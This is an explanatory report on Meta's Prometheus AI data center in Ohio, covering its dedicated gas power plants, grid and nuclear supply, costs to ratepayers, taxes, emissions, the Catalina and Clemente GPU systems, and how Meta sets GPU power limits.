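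Large power plants in Ohio need approval from the Ohio Power Siting Board. Will-Power filed its first papers for Socrates South in March 2025, and the board approved the plant in June. Gas Processing News' *OPSB approves construction of Licking County (U.S.) natural gas-fired power plant* (2025) describes the site as part of a 740-acre campus where Sidecat already had several data centers and was building another next to the plant. The board capped the plant's output at 200 megawatts and ruled out a connection to PJM's grid. It approved Socrates North in September, with 30 conditions meant to limit the effects of building and running the plant, according to the Ohio Power Siting Board's *OPSB authorizes construction of Licking County power plant* (2025).

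Socrates South started up in August 2026, 17 months after the first filing. Permitting took about three of those months and construction the other 14. Williams saved time by using many small machines instead of a few large ones. Each plant has 15 gas turbines and 15 piston engines. Jaclyn Presnal, who leads this business at Williams, said small units help meet customers' demands for both speed and reliability, according to S&P Global's *Williams to use modular gas units in early data center power projects* (2026).

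Small units make a plant more reliable because a single failure removes little of its output. At 95 degrees Fahrenheit, the 30 machines at Socrates South can together produce 258 megawatts. The largest turbines produce about 23 megawatts each, so the plant could still deliver its full 200 megawatts on a hot day if two of them failed. This spare capacity partly makes up for the lack of diesel generators at the tents.

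Each plant also has batteries, which Cleanview estimates at 86 megawatts per plant. They cover failures and smooth out sudden changes in demand. GPUs that train in lockstep finish their calculations at about the same moment, and power use can drop sharply while they exchange results. A regional grid can absorb such swings easily, but an isolated 200-megawatt plant needs batteries.

The infrared video from August 31 showed that four of the six southern tents were warm and that the turbines running at Socrates South made up about 69% of the plant's permitted output. They made up only 45% of its installed capacity, which is about 307 megawatts according to measuredai. Permitted output is the fairer comparison because the extra machines are spares, but it is less certain than the close match between the shares of warm tents and running turbines suggests. A day earlier, Fisher and Abi-Nader had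 written that the plant was delivering 200 megawatts, which the video makes unlikely.

Epoch AI's estimate for the tents may depend on the plant as well. Dividing 200 megawatts by six tents and then by 1.3, the usual allowance for cooling and other loads, gives its figure of about 26 megawatts per tent. That figure probably comes from the plant's permit. If the tents need less power than the plant can supply, the estimated total for the site would be too high.

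The siting board approved a third plant, Socrates the Younger, in June 2026. Farm and Dairy's *Ohio Power Siting Board approves fifth natural gas power plant* reports a capacity of 250 megawatts, 116 megawatts of batteries and a 109-acre site. Epoch AI expects the plant to power six more northern tents from the third quarter of 2028. Those tents already looked finished in August 2026, so they could wait almost two years for electricity.

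Williams has also proposed a 500-megawatt plant called Neo. Farm and Dairy says it would serve "nearby data centers". *Tell the Ohio Power Siting Board* (Becker, 2026), which urges readers to oppose the plant, says it is for Prometheus. If Becker is right, Meta is planning a much larger site than Epoch AI projects. With the usual allowance for cooling, 500 megawatts would run at least 175,000 more GPUs.

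### What comes from the grid?

Meta has also found a temporary source of grid power. AEP Ohio built the Green Chapel substation for two chip factories Intel planned nearby, but Intel slowed construction in July 2025 and left the substation idle. WYSO's *Meta wants to draw power for unused New Albany electrical substation* (2025) reports that Meta and the utility asked to use it for Meta's data center from January 2026 to the end of 2028, through four temporary lines. The utilities commission approved the plan in December 2025, according to the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *OMA Energy Weekly Briefing* (2025). Under the agreement, Meta could draw 120 megawatts by March 2026 and 250 from April.

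The table lists the supplies, with Epoch AI's projected dates for Socrates North and Socrates the Younger.

| Supply | Maximum (MW) | From the grid? | In service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Socrates South | 200 | No | Since August 2026 |
| Socrates North | 200 | No | November 2026 (projected) |
| Socrates the Younger | 250 | No | Third quarter of 2028 (projected) |
| Neo (possibly for Meta) | 500 | No | Proposed |
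| Green Chapel substation | 250 | Yes | 2026 to 2028 |

Socrates the Younger has the same capacity as the Green Chapel supply and should start a few months before that supply ends. Meta may therefore intend to run the last six tents from the substation first and switch them to gas in 2028. In that case, which Epoch AI's timeline does not include, Prometheus could pass a gigawatt of IT power in July 2027, a year earlier than Epoch AI projects. The only evidence for this plan is that the capacities and dates match, and in August Epoch AI still considered none of the northern tents to have a working supply.

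### What do the nuclear contracts add?

Meta (2026) announced in January that it would support up to 6.6 gigawatts of nuclear projects, which would "deliver power to the grids that support our operations", including Prometheus. That wording is accurate, because a nuclear plant feeds the regional grid, where its power mixes with that of other generators, and Meta pays for an amount that the plant puts in. No reactor has a direct line to New Albany, and the tents that run on Socrates power have no grid connection, so nuclear electricity cannot reach them.

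Most of the new reactors are also years away. According to World Nuclear News' *Meta announces 'landmark' agreements for new nuclear*, TerraPower could deliver up to 690 megawatts from two reactors as early as 2032, and another 2.1 gigawatts by 2035. The deal with Vistra also pays for upgrades to raise the output of its existing reactors. The deal may keep those reactors open longer, but their existing output was already reaching the grid before Meta signed.

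The contracts could matter more in the 2030s. Cleanview thinks Meta will probably connect the tents to the grid once the ten-year gas agreement expires.

### Who pays for the electricity?

Ohio households paid an average of $42 a month more for electricity in late 2025 than in 2021, according to an association of energy assistance officials cited in *Hollow Promises in Ohio's Silicon Heartland* (Chapman, 2026). Chapman argues that residents are paying for the data center boom, but acknowledges other causes, including higher natural gas prices. The $42 therefore doesn't measure how much data centers add to a household's bill, let alone how much Meta adds. Fisher and Abi-Nader call the evidence that data centers raise rates "mixed and inconclusive", though they accept that fast-growing demand pushes prices up.

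The clearest risk to households is that a utility builds equipment for a data center that then uses less power than planned. AEP Ohio's data center tariff addresses this by requiring new data centers of 25 megawatts or more to sign a 12-year contract and pay for at least 85% of the capacity they reserve. For example, a company that reserves 100 megawatts and uses 40 still pays for 85.

Meta opposed these terms. In October 2024, Sidecat joined Microsoft, Amazon, Google and others in a rival proposal that favored flexibility over what the companies called "arbitrary" terms, according to Power Magazine. AEP Ohio, the commission's staff and the Ohio Consumers' Counsel, which represents households, backed the stricter version. The commission chose it in July 2025, and AEP Ohio (2025) welcomed the ruling as protection for its other customers. In September the commission rejected the technology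 companies' appeal (Evans, 2025, *Ohio regulators turn down appeal, OK utility's data center billing plan*).

The tariff applies to Meta's power from Green Chapel, although that agreement lasts only three years. Other customers probably benefit from the agreement, because they would have paid for the substation through their rates under the original deal with Intel. AEP Ohio says Meta's charges will now cover the substation's full cost, which measuredai puts at about $85 million. That assurance concerns the substation, not the two transmission lines that measuredai links to the same connection, which cost a further $209 million.

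The tariff doesn't apply to the Socrates plants, because they take nothing from AEP Ohio. A siting board spokesman said of the third plant that "taxpayers and ratepayers will not pay any of the costs" (Beasley, 2026, *Central Ohio Data Center Will Have Its Own Power Plant*). That is fair for the cost of building it, but indirect costs are harder to rule out, because the plants buy gas in the same market as utilities' power stations and households that heat with gas. A few hundred megawatts would hardly change the price, but the effect could grow if many data centers do the same. Miller (2026), in *Tuesday hearing about a gas-fired power plant in Licking County*, counts six gas plants planned or under construction in a county with more than 50 data centers.

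### Taxes and jobs

The public does give up tax revenue. New Albany has granted Meta a 15-year exemption from all property tax on its new buildings, and measuredai reports that the area covered has grown from 200 acres to about 488. Ohio also exempts data center equipment from sales tax if a company invests at least $100 million and has a yearly payroll of $1.5 million at the site, which fifteen employees earning $100,000 each would satisfy. At the state's rate of 5.75%, a full exemption would save a company $575 million on $10 billion of equipment.

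In its application to use Green Chapel, Meta cited 300 full-time jobs and $1.5 billion of investment in New Albany since 2017. That investment figure must exclude most of the computers, since Epoch AI estimates the capital cost of Prometheus alone at $17.8 billion. Construction employs more people, over 5,000 at its peak according to Meta, but those jobs are temporary.

Fisher and Abi-Nader credit Socrates South with another 6,300 construction jobs, $640 million in wages and benefits, and $53 million in state and local tax. The wages look too high for the plant alone. If Socrates South accounted for half of the two plants' $1.6 billion cost, wages and benefits would equal 80% of its share, leaving little for 30 turbines and engines. The figures probably include estimated jobs at suppliers and local businesses.

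### Air pollution

The air permit for Socrates South allows up to 1.5 million tons of greenhouse gases a year, measured as carbon dioxide, and 239 tons of nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog. According to measuredai, every machine has catalysts that remove some of the nitrogen oxides and carbon monoxide. The permit limits are based on what the equipment could emit, and actual emissions should be lower.

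Becker points out that the plant uses simple-cycle turbines, the least efficient kind. They release their hot exhaust, whereas larger plants often use it to make steam and generate more power. The permit supports this criticism. Even if every machine ran at full power all year, 1.5 million tons would come to about 0.51 metric tons per megawatt-hour. Meta's data for 2024 imply 0.42 for the local grid. By this measure, the gas plant emits at least a fifth more for the same electricity.

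Meta says it matches all the electricity its New Albany site uses with clean and renewable energy, and its solar and wind contracts in the region total 836 megawatts, of which 396 are operating. Such contracts can offset emissions on paper and add clean power elsewhere, but they don't make the air near the plant any cleaner. The air permit treats Will-Power and Sidecat as separate sources, so Will-Power is legally responsible for the pollution. measuredai concludes that none of this pollution will appear in Meta's emissions figures for New Albany, although the usual accounting rules count purchased electricity among a buyer's indirect emissions.

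State officials have mostly defended the plants by citing cost and speed. When the board approved Socrates North, Governor Mike DeWine said such projects help in "protecting consumers from increased costs", and Jenifer French, who chairs both the siting board and the utilities commission, said they "meet a vital need". By Becker's figures, Neo could emit about 3.5 million tons of greenhouse gases a year, more than twice the limit for Socrates South. The board scheduled a public hearing on Neo for October 6, 2026.

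## What computers fill the buildings?

Prometheus uses two generations of NVIDIA computers. The older system, Catalina, has GB200 chips, and the newer one, Clemente, has GB300 chips. Lee and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that a third system, with NVIDIA's Vera Rubin chips, was "arriving soon". Each system joins 72 GPUs so closely that they work almost as one processor. Meta built Catalina quite differently from NVIDIA's standard version because it wanted a faster network between GPUs and had to fit the machines into halls meant for web servers.

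### Why join 72 GPUs?

NVLink is NVIDIA's fastest connection between GPUs, and a group of GPUs that share it is called an NVLink domain. Before the GB200, a domain was usually a single server with eight GPUs. Meta's previous machine, Grand Teton, held eight H100s, according to ServeTheHome's *This is the Meta Grand Teton 8x NVIDIA H100 AI Machine*. Some Blackwell servers also have eight GPUs, and *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a cluster of 63 of these servers.

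In a standard 72-GPU domain, each GPU has 18 NVLink ports, one for each of 18 switch chips, so any GPU can reach any other through a single switch. *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026) gives the bandwidth as 1.8 terabytes a second per GPU. That figure counts both directions, so a GPU can send 900 gigabytes a second. Training traffic between domains travels over the back-end network, where each GPU in Catalina can send 100 gigabytes a second, a ninth of its NVLink rate.

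Engineers therefore usually put the parts of a job that communicate most inside a domain. In tensor parallelism, for example, several GPUs each do part of the same multiplication and have to combine their results at every layer of the model. Expert parallelism also requires a lot of communication. Ardestani and colleagues planned their cluster around mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks, or experts, and send each token through only a few. The experts sit on different GPUs, so each token's data has to travel to the right ones and back. Data-parallel replicas communicate less often, because they only pool their gradients at the end of a step, so they can use the slower network, as they do in the cluster of eight-GPU servers.

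Suppose a model has 100 layers, and each GPU sends one gigabyte per layer on the way forward through the model and another on the way back. Sending those 200 gigabytes takes about 0.2 seconds over NVLink, or 1% of a 20-second training step. Over Catalina's back-end network it would take two seconds, or 10%. Software can hide some of this delay by sending data while the GPUs calculate, but not when the next calculation needs the result of the transfer.

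Larger domains also have more memory. Eight H100s with 80 gigabytes each have 640 gigabytes in total, but the parameters of a 400-billion-parameter model alone take up 800 gigabytes. Catalina's 13.4 terabytes can hold the parameters, gradients and other values needed to train a model of that size, so the busiest exchanges can stay on NVLink.

### Inside Catalina

Meta (2024) presented Catalina at that year's summit of the Open Compute Project, an industry group that Meta founded to share hardware designs. NVIDIA's standard GB200 system has all 72 GPUs in one rack. Meta splits them between two racks of 36 and calls the pair a pod.

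Each rack contains 18 compute trays, which are flat servers that technicians can slide out. Nine NVLink switch trays separate ten of the compute trays from the other eight. Each Catalina compute tray has two GPUs and two of NVIDIA's Grace CPUs, which are general-purpose processors that run the operating system and prepare data for the GPUs. NVIDIA's standard tray has four GPUs and two CPUs, so Meta needs twice as many trays for the same number of GPUs.

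Thick bundles of cable connect the switches in one rack to those in the other. Data moving between GPUs in different racks passes through a switch in each rack. Software can still treat the 72 GPUs as one domain, but the extra cables and switches add parts that can fail.

Three network cards also connect each GPU to the rest of the data center. Two 400-gigabit cards connect it to the back-end network, and a 200-gigabit card connects it to a separate network for storage and general access.

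Power supplies in the rack convert alternating current to direct current at 48 volts, which a metal bar at the back carries to the trays, according to Mujtaba in *Meta's Catalina Pod AI System Couples NVIDIA's Blackwell GB200 NVL72*. Arnold and Bowman report that Catalina was the first system to use a version of Meta's open rack design that can deliver 93.5 kilowatts. Ardestani and colleagues calculate that a rack would draw about 72 kilowatts if all its components drew maximum power at once. Two racks would draw 144 kilowatts, close to the 140 that Meta gives elsewhere.

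### Why did Meta double the number of CPUs?

The main reason for the extra CPUs is the network. A Grace CPU has only enough input and output connections for two 400-gigabit back-end cards. In NVIDIA's standard design, two GPUs share a CPU, so each GPU gets the equivalent of one card, or 400 gigabits a second. In Meta's version, which NVIDIA calls Ariel, each GPU has its own CPU and therefore two cards, or 800 gigabits a second. Lee and colleagues say this let Meta deploy 800 gigabits per GPU earlier than the rest of the industry.

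H100 servers typically had 400 gigabits per GPU as well. Meta expected a GB200 to do 2.4 times the work of an H100 in pre-training, so the standard design would have had much more computing power for the same network speed.

Ardestani and colleagues projected how much clusters of different sizes would gain from 100 gigabytes a second instead of 50. They chose the faster design because they expected their cluster to become part of the larger 1-gigawatt buildout, which implies that the gain grows with cluster size.

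A simple calculation shows why it should. If 72 GPUs hold one copy of a 400-billion-parameter model, each is responsible for about 11 gigabytes of gradients. A common method of averaging gradients across *N* replicas has each GPU send

$$\text{data sent} = 2 \times \frac{N-1}{N} \times \text{gradient size}$$

With many replicas, this comes to about 22 gigabytes per GPU, regardless of the exact number of replicas. Sending that much takes 0.44 seconds at 50 gigabytes a second and 0.22 at 100. If the GPUs first calculate for 20 seconds, the faster network speeds up the step by only about 1%. With ten times as many GPUs and the same total data per step, each GPU calculates for only two seconds, and the faster network speeds up the step by 10%. Real gains depend on how much of the transfer happens during the calculation, so these percentages illustrate the trend and are not a forecast for Prometheus.

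SemiAnalysis had expected Meta to be the main user of Ariel for a different reason. Meta's recommendation systems, which choose posts and advertisements, store huge tables of information about users and content in CPU memory, so they need more CPU power and memory for each GPU than language models do. Arnold and Bowman's comparison partly supports this explanation, because a Catalina pod has 34.6 terabytes of CPU memory, compared with 17.3 in the standard system. But Ardestani and colleagues, who planned the cluster, call network speed the primary reason. Meta may well have liked a design that suited both kinds of work.

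The extra hardware uses electricity that could otherwise run GPUs. Ardestani and colleagues allow 100 watts for each CPU and its memory, so the 36 extra CPUs in a pod draw 3.6 kilowatts. The 18 extra switch chips draw about 9.4 kilowatts, close to SemiAnalysis' estimate that splitting a domain over two racks adds 10 kilowatts. Meta's cluster of 83,000 GPUs has about 1,150 pods, so the extra CPUs and switch chips draw about 15 megawatts in total, or a tenth of the 150 megawatts available.

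Most of that comes from using two racks, which Meta's older halls might have required anyway. SemiAnalysis expected most buyers to choose a two-rack system because their buildings couldn't support 120 kilowatts in a single rack. The CPUs alone account for about 4 megawatts, less than 3% of the cluster's power. Meta keeps the power use of its network cards confidential, but a gain of a few percent in training speed would probably justify the design.

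### Liquid cooling without water pipes

In its older halls, which have no water pipes for cooling computers, Meta uses air-assisted liquid cooling, a design it presented at the Open Compute Project's 2022 summit (Meta, 2022).

Liquid still flows in a closed loop through cold plates on the chips, according to Data Center Frontier's *Meta Plans Shift to Liquid Cooling for its Data Center Infrastructure*. The heat exchanger works like a car radiator, passing the heat to the room's air rather than to water in the building's pipes. The building's ordinary air cooling must then remove that heat.

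In Catalina, the pumps and heat exchangers fill two racks beside each compute rack. A pod therefore has two compute racks and four cooling racks. The 83,000-GPU cluster needs about 2,300 compute racks and 4,600 cooling racks.

Leaks are dangerous because the liquid runs within centimeters of live electronics. Sensors check the cold plates, trays, racks and floor for leaks, and a controller in each compute rack responds according to the leak's size and location. For a small leak, it only sends a report, and technicians can replace the tray without an emergency shutdown. For a larger leak inside a tray, it puts the equipment on standby and stops the liquid. If the rack's own pipes leak, it also cuts the power. Mujtaba reports that the controller sits near the top of the rack so that a leak can't drip on it and switch it off.

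The cooling equipment uses little electricity. Ardestani and colleagues allow about 1.6 kilowatts for it per compute rack, or 3% of the rack's power. For the whole cluster that comes to some 3.7 megawatts, enough to run about 2,000 more GPUs. This figure doesn't include the building's own fans and chillers.

The floor space looks like a more serious waste, since a hall with its own cooling water and enough power could fit the same 72 GPUs in a single rack. Meta is arguably compensating for unsuitable buildings. According to Mujtaba, Meta uses these units because they let it install dense, liquid-cooled racks in its existing data centers.

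That is a good reason when a building runs out of power before space. A traditional building of 500,000 square feet and 30 megawatts would hold about 16,600 GPUs. Even at six racks per pod, those GPUs would need only about 1,400 racks, or one for every 360 square feet. Corridors, offices and electrical rooms take up much of that area, but packing the GPUs more tightly would not let Meta run any more of them. Catalina can also use a building's water supply where there is one, so Meta did not have to design a separate computer for its newer halls.

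### What changes with Clemente?

Work on Clemente was under way by May 2025. By then, an engineer at the manufacturer Foxconn had submitted Linux code to support a small chip that monitors and controls the "Meta Clemente compute-tray" (Kozlowski, 2025). In February 2026, Meta and NVIDIA announced a wider agreement that included GB300 systems. According to StorageNewsletter's *Meta Builds AI Infrastructure with Nvidia* (2026), Meta will use a single architecture in its own data centers and those of NVIDIA's cloud partners, to make them simpler to operate.

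The GB300 is not much faster than the GB200 for training, and Epoch AI counts each as 2.5 H100s. The GB300's main advantage is its larger memory. Supermicro's *SuperServer SRS-GB300-NVL72*, a specification for one manufacturer's version, lists 288 gigabytes per GPU, about 55% more than in Catalina. A GPU can use the extra memory to hold a larger share of the model or process more data at once. In reinforcement learning, it can also work on more attempts at once, because each unfinished attempt takes up memory.

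The standard GB300 system can also reach 800 gigabits per GPU without extra CPUs, because it uses a newer network card, so Meta's main reason for giving each GPU its own CPU no longer applies. Not every buyer uses the full speed. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained on 6,144 GB300s with 400 gigabits each. A faster network should matter less at that size than on a cluster with hundreds of thousands of GPUs.

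The table compares Catalina with NVIDIA's standard systems. Clemente may differ from the standard GB300 system, as Catalina does from the standard GB200. The power figures are maximums, and the GB300 figure comes from GIGABYTE's *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*.

| | Standard GB200 | Catalina (GB200) | Standard GB300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 72 | 72 | 72 |
| Grace CPUs | 36 | 72 | 36 |
| GPU memory (terabytes) | 13.4 | 13.4 | 20.7 |
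| Back-end network per GPU (gigabits per second) | 400 | 800 | Up to 800 |
| NVLink switch chips | 18 | 36 | 18 |
| Compute racks | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Power (kilowatts) | 120 | 144 | 140 |

A single GB300 rack can draw about 140 kilowatts, one and a half times the 93.5 kilowatts that a Catalina rack can deliver. If Clemente uses one rack, Meta must have given it a stronger power supply. A one-rack Clemente would also suit halls with water pipes much better, because without them it would need about four cooling racks beside it, at Catalina's ratio.

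### Vera Rubin

NVIDIA's next system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, also has 72 GPUs in a domain but replaces the Grace CPU with the new Vera CPU. According to NVIDIA's specifications, each GPU has 3.6 terabytes a second of NVLink bandwidth, twice Blackwell's, and 288 gigabytes of memory, the same as the GB300. *NVIDIA ramps up Vera Rubin AI system for cloud giants* (Mitchell, 2026) reported in July that production was increasing and that racks were already running at CoreWeave, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Meta was not on that list, and three months later it was still waiting for the systems to reach Prometheus.

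Cooling will change more than the domain size will. In Catalina, liquid cools the GPUs, CPUs and NVLink switches, but fans cool the storage drives, some network cards and several smaller parts. NVIDIA describes the Vera Rubin compute tray as 100% liquid-cooled. A hall with air-assisted cooling could in principle still run the tray, but the cooling racks would have to handle all of its heat.

NVIDIA also has a financial interest in how well the new system works for Meta. On October 27, Lilly (2026) reported in *NVIDIA Bets $3 Billion On Meta* that NVIDIA was investing $3 billion in Meta's share offering and that the companies would optimize Vera Rubin for the Muse models. The February agreement also covers Vera CPUs, which Meta might deploy at scale in 2027.

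Meta expects to need racks that hold more than 72 GPUs. In October 2025 Rabinovitsj, its vice president for AI hardware, said it would need a rack for up to 256 AI chips by the third quarter of 2027, according to Fierce Network. Rabinovitsj compared the mass of such racks to that of an African elephant, and said that a tray weighing 60 to 70 pounds sags in the middle unless engineers reinforce it. Meta had to design a new kind of tug to pull the racks around its data centers.

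### Can one job use several generations?

A single job can use different kinds of GPU, but in synchronous training the older ones could become stragglers.

Suppose half the GPUs in a training job are newer and twice as fast as the rest. If every GPU gets the same amount of data, the newer ones finish in 10 seconds, then wait another 10 for the older ones. If software instead gave the newer GPUs two thirds of the data, both groups would finish in about 13 seconds. When averaging gradients, the software would then have to give more weight to the replicas (copies of the model) that processed more data. Engineers would also have to keep each replica on one type of GPU, or divide the model unevenly among the replica's GPUs.

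Mixing Catalina and Clemente in one job should slow training only slightly, because their GPUs train at about the same rate. Memory is a bigger problem. If the job splits its model evenly, each share has to fit in the 186 gigabytes of a Catalina GPU, which would leave a third of each Clemente GPU's memory unused. Adding Vera Rubin could waste much more time if Meta divides the work equally, because the faster GPUs would have to wait for the slower ones. Running a pre-training job on one generation at a time would be easier but would limit the job to part of the cluster.

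Reinforcement learning gives Meta more freedom to mix GPU types, because the GPUs that generate attempts don't have to finish each training step together with the GPUs that update the model. The GPUs generating attempts can also be the majority. In Beam's largest reinforcement learning run, which used about 10,500 GPUs, 3.9 to 5.4 GPUs generated attempts for every one that trained. With a similar split, Meta could train on one generation of GPU and generate attempts on the others, without faster chips having to wait at every step for slower ones.

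## How does Meta decide how much power each GPU may draw?

Meta limits its GB200 GPUs to less power than they can use. Each can draw up to 1,200 watts, but Meta planned a cluster around a power limit of 960 watts per GPU and later raised it to 1,020. The limit slows each GPU slightly but lets more GPUs run on the site's fixed supply of electricity, so the cluster as a whole gets more training done.

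These figures come from the May 2026 paper by Ardestani and colleagues, which follows a 150-megawatt cluster of 83,000 GB200s from planning to daily operation. Meta's engineers must choose a new GPU's power limit and decide how many to buy six to twelve months before it goes on general sale, using only the manufacturer's early data. Once the machines are running, the engineers measure their actual power use and adjust the limit. From then on, software changes the limits of individual GPUs while they work.

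### Is this cluster part of Prometheus?

Ardestani and colleagues describe five buildings that are "part of the larger 1 GW AI cluster buildout". They don't name the cluster, but we can infer with fair confidence that it is Prometheus. Meta (2025) described Prometheus as a 1-gigawatt cluster across five or more buildings in one region, including several traditional halls. Lee and colleagues confirm that Prometheus uses both traditional buildings and Catalina systems, and the 83,000 GPUs are in Catalina systems in traditional halls.

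The timing also fits. Hyperion, the other giant cluster Meta had announced by then, was not due to start until 2028, but Ardestani and colleagues show cooling power measured in the first ten months of 2025.

The number of buildings is weak evidence that the 83,000 GPUs are at Prometheus, because Meta's earlier cluster of 129,000 H100s also filled five. Even if the GPUs are somewhere else, Meta probably uses the same method at Prometheus, since it has already applied the method to AMD's GPUs and its own AI chips. The best power limit could be different for the GB300s.

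### More GPUs or faster ones?

A higher power limit makes each GPU faster but leaves room for fewer of them. The engineers look for the limit *p* that gives the highest throughput *T*, the amount of training the whole cluster does per second:

$$T(p) = N(p) \times f(p)$$

Here *N*(*p*) is the number of GPUs that fit within the supply and *f*(*p*) is the speed of each. To find *N*(*p*), the engineers divide the total IT power by *g*(*p*), the power they have to set aside for one GPU and its share of the other equipment:

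$$g(p) = \delta \left( p + \frac{P_{\text{fix}}}{n} + P_{\text{net}} \right)$$

*P*<sub>fix</sub> is the power of everything else in the rack, such as CPUs and fans, and *n* is the number of GPUs that share it. *P*<sub>net</sub> is the GPU's share of the network switches. The factor δ is about 0.9, because the parts of a rack hardly ever reach their highest power all at once. (The equation in the paper divides by δ, which would raise the allowance instead of lowering it. The paper's own rack budget multiplies by it, as here.)

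Because the total power supply is fixed, the limit that gives the highest throughput also gives the most work per watt. The table shows Meta's simulated projections for large pre-training jobs, with values at 1,200 watts set to 100. The GPU counts follow from the other two columns.

| Power limit (watts) | Speed of each GPU | Number of GPUs | Total throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
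| 1,000 | 95 | 115 | 109 |
| 900 | 88 | 120 | 106 |

Lowering each GPU's limit from 1,200 to 1,000 watts cuts its power use by a sixth. If GPUs were the only equipment, 20% more of them could run on the same total power. But each extra GPU also needs its share of CPUs, fans and switches, which use as much power as before, so only about 15% more fit. Each GPU runs at 95% of full speed, so total output rises by about 9% (1.15 × 0.95 ≈ 1.09). At 900 watts, even more GPUs fit, but each slows down so much that the gain shrinks to 6%.

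Meta settled on a limit of 960 watts per GPU, 80% of the 1,200-watt maximum. Ardestani and colleagues put the optimum at about 1,000 watts in one passage and at 960 in another, but throughput changes little near its peak. After setting aside power for the network, storage and other services, Meta had 118 megawatts for the compute racks. At 49.6 kilowatts per rack of 36 GPUs, that is enough for about 86,000 GPUs, compared with 74,000 at the 1,200-watt limit. The researchers calculate that the lower limit raises total throughput by about 11%.

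That figure is probably a little high, because it depends on rounded estimates of GPU speed. If a GPU loses 5% of its speed at a limit of 1,000 watts and 12% at 900 watts, it should lose between 5% and 8% at 960 watts. The total gain would then be 7% to 10%. Meta never built the 1,200-watt version, so either figure is a projection.

The formula also accounts for power but not the price of GPUs. The lower limit means buying 12,000 more GPUs, which would cost about $720 million at Cleanview's estimate of $60,000 each. The number of GPUs rises by 16% but their total work rises by at most 11%, so Meta gets slightly less training for each dollar it spends on chips. This makes sense for a company that can buy more GPUs but can't get more electricity. A company with spare power would do better to run its GPUs at full speed.

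In the end, Meta installed about 83,000 GPUs, not 86,000. One reason was that the network switches had a limited number of ports.

### Why do the last 200 watts add so little speed?

A GPU spends much of each training step on work that extra power doesn't speed up. Suppose a step takes 10 seconds: five on arithmetic, three on moving data in and out of memory, and two on exchanging results with other GPUs. If a lower power limit makes the arithmetic take 10% longer, the step takes 10.5 seconds, only 5% longer.

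Heavy arithmetic benefits most from extra power, but the benefit shrinks as power rises. A chip needs a higher voltage to run at a higher clock speed, so its power use rises faster than its speed. Many calculations aren't heavy enough for this to matter. Engineers measure this by arithmetic intensity, the number of operations a GPU performs for each byte of data it handles. In Meta's tests of matrix multiplication, the power limit made little difference below about 1,500 operations per byte, because these calculations seldom use the chip's full speed.

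Lowering a GPU's power limit from 1,200 watts to 1,000 reduces its speed by 5%, and lowering it another 100 watts reduces its speed by 7 more percentage points. The second loss is larger partly because limits below about 1,000 watts slow the memory as well as the arithmetic. Memory speed is the same at 1,000 watts as at 1,200, but it is 15% lower at 800. Exchanging results with other GPUs takes about the same time at all of these limits.

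### From the switchboard to the rack

Electricity reaches a rack through three levels of equipment. A main switchboard takes power from the grid, after transformers have lowered the voltage, and feeds several smaller switchboards. These feed power panels, which supply the racks. Each level has a power limit, and a circuit breaker cuts the power if the load stays above that limit for too long. The limit is about 3 megawatts for a main switchboard and 197.5 kilowatts for a panel, which is enough for three Catalina racks and their cooling units.

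The cluster has 60 main switchboards, three in each of the four halls per building. At Meta's traditional 2.5 megawatts each, they add up to the cluster's nominal 150 megawatts. Here, the engineers assigned each switchboard 2.7 megawatts of IT power and left 0.3 megawatts for cooling and other mechanical equipment. The IT total is therefore 162 megawatts, 8% above nominal, which matches the 8% that Ardestani and colleagues list as power oversubscription. Oversubscription means assigning equipment more power than its supply can carry at once, on the assumption that the peaks will rarely coincide.

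Meta takes the same risk at lower levels of the power system. The panels under a switchboard can have a higher combined rating than the switchboard, and a rack whose parts could together draw 72 kilowatts gets a budget of 49.6. This risk is greatest in summer, when cooling needs the most power. At one main switchboard, cooling and other mechanical equipment briefly used more power than the engineers had planned for.

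Oversubscription also accounts for part of the GB200s' projected advantage over older GPUs. The five buildings could power about 108,000 H100s at 700 watts each, and Ardestani and colleagues project that 86,000 GB200s would do 1.9 times as much work. But they list 8% oversubscription for the GB200s and none for the H100s. With the same oversubscription for both, the GB200s would do about 1.8 times as much.

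### How does uneven placement waste power?

Between 5% and 10% of the cluster's power is stranded, meaning the supply exists but the GPUs can't use it. At a 150-megawatt site, that is 7.5 to 15 megawatts, enough for roughly 4,000 to 8,000 more GPUs.

Some switchboards carry a heavier load than others because the halls hold a mix of equipment. Compute racks need far more power than racks of network switches, storage or cooling pumps, and technicians have to place racks where there is enough floor space, cooling and cable. On average, a main switchboard has about 160 kilowatts to spare, or roughly 100 watts for each GPU it feeds, but 13% have less than 50 kilowatts.

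Each main switchboard supplies about 1,400 GPUs, so 50 kilowatts is only 36 watts per GPU. If Meta raised every GPU's limit by 100 watts, most switchboards could carry the extra load, but the fullest ones would be well over their planned maximum. Raising the limit only where there is room would do little for a job that spans the whole cluster, because the faster GPUs would have to wait for the others at every step. The limit for all 83,000 GPUs therefore depends on how much the fullest switchboards can carry.

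The panels are less of a problem, with an average of 26 kilowatts to spare, or more than 200 watts per GPU. Meta can reduce the load on the fullest switchboards and panels by moving racks of storage and other supporting equipment elsewhere. Ardestani and colleagues consider moving GPU racks impractical because it would mean re-laying much of the optical fiber and interrupting training.

### How did Meta find another 60 watts per GPU?

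After installation, the engineers found that the racks were using less power than the meters built into their power supplies showed. When they connected an oscilloscope to the input of a rack, they saw that its meter consistently read too high. The combined meter readings for all the racks on a panel were also higher than the reading from the panel's own, more accurate sensor. The cause is probably a mixture of different averaging methods and deliberate caution, since a meter that reads too low could lead operators to overload a circuit.

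The engineers didn't need to replace the meters. They compared several ways of summarizing each minute's readings, and the 70th percentile came closest to the panel sensor's measurements. If a meter gives ten readings in a minute, for example, this is roughly the seventh lowest. Using the highest reading would have made every rack seem closer to its budget than it was.

The engineers then ran a test model at different power limits. At 1,020 watts per GPU, the corrected rack power closely matched the budget, so they raised the limit from 960 watts to 1,020. Ardestani and colleagues estimate that this makes the expected jobs 2% to 3% faster. Across 83,000 GPUs, the extra 60 watts come to 5 megawatts, or about 3% of the site's power, so the speedup is roughly proportional to the added power. The test used a dense model, which applies all its parameters to every token, whereas the planners had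 assumed mixture-of-experts models. A job with a different pattern of power use might differ more from the budget, in either direction.

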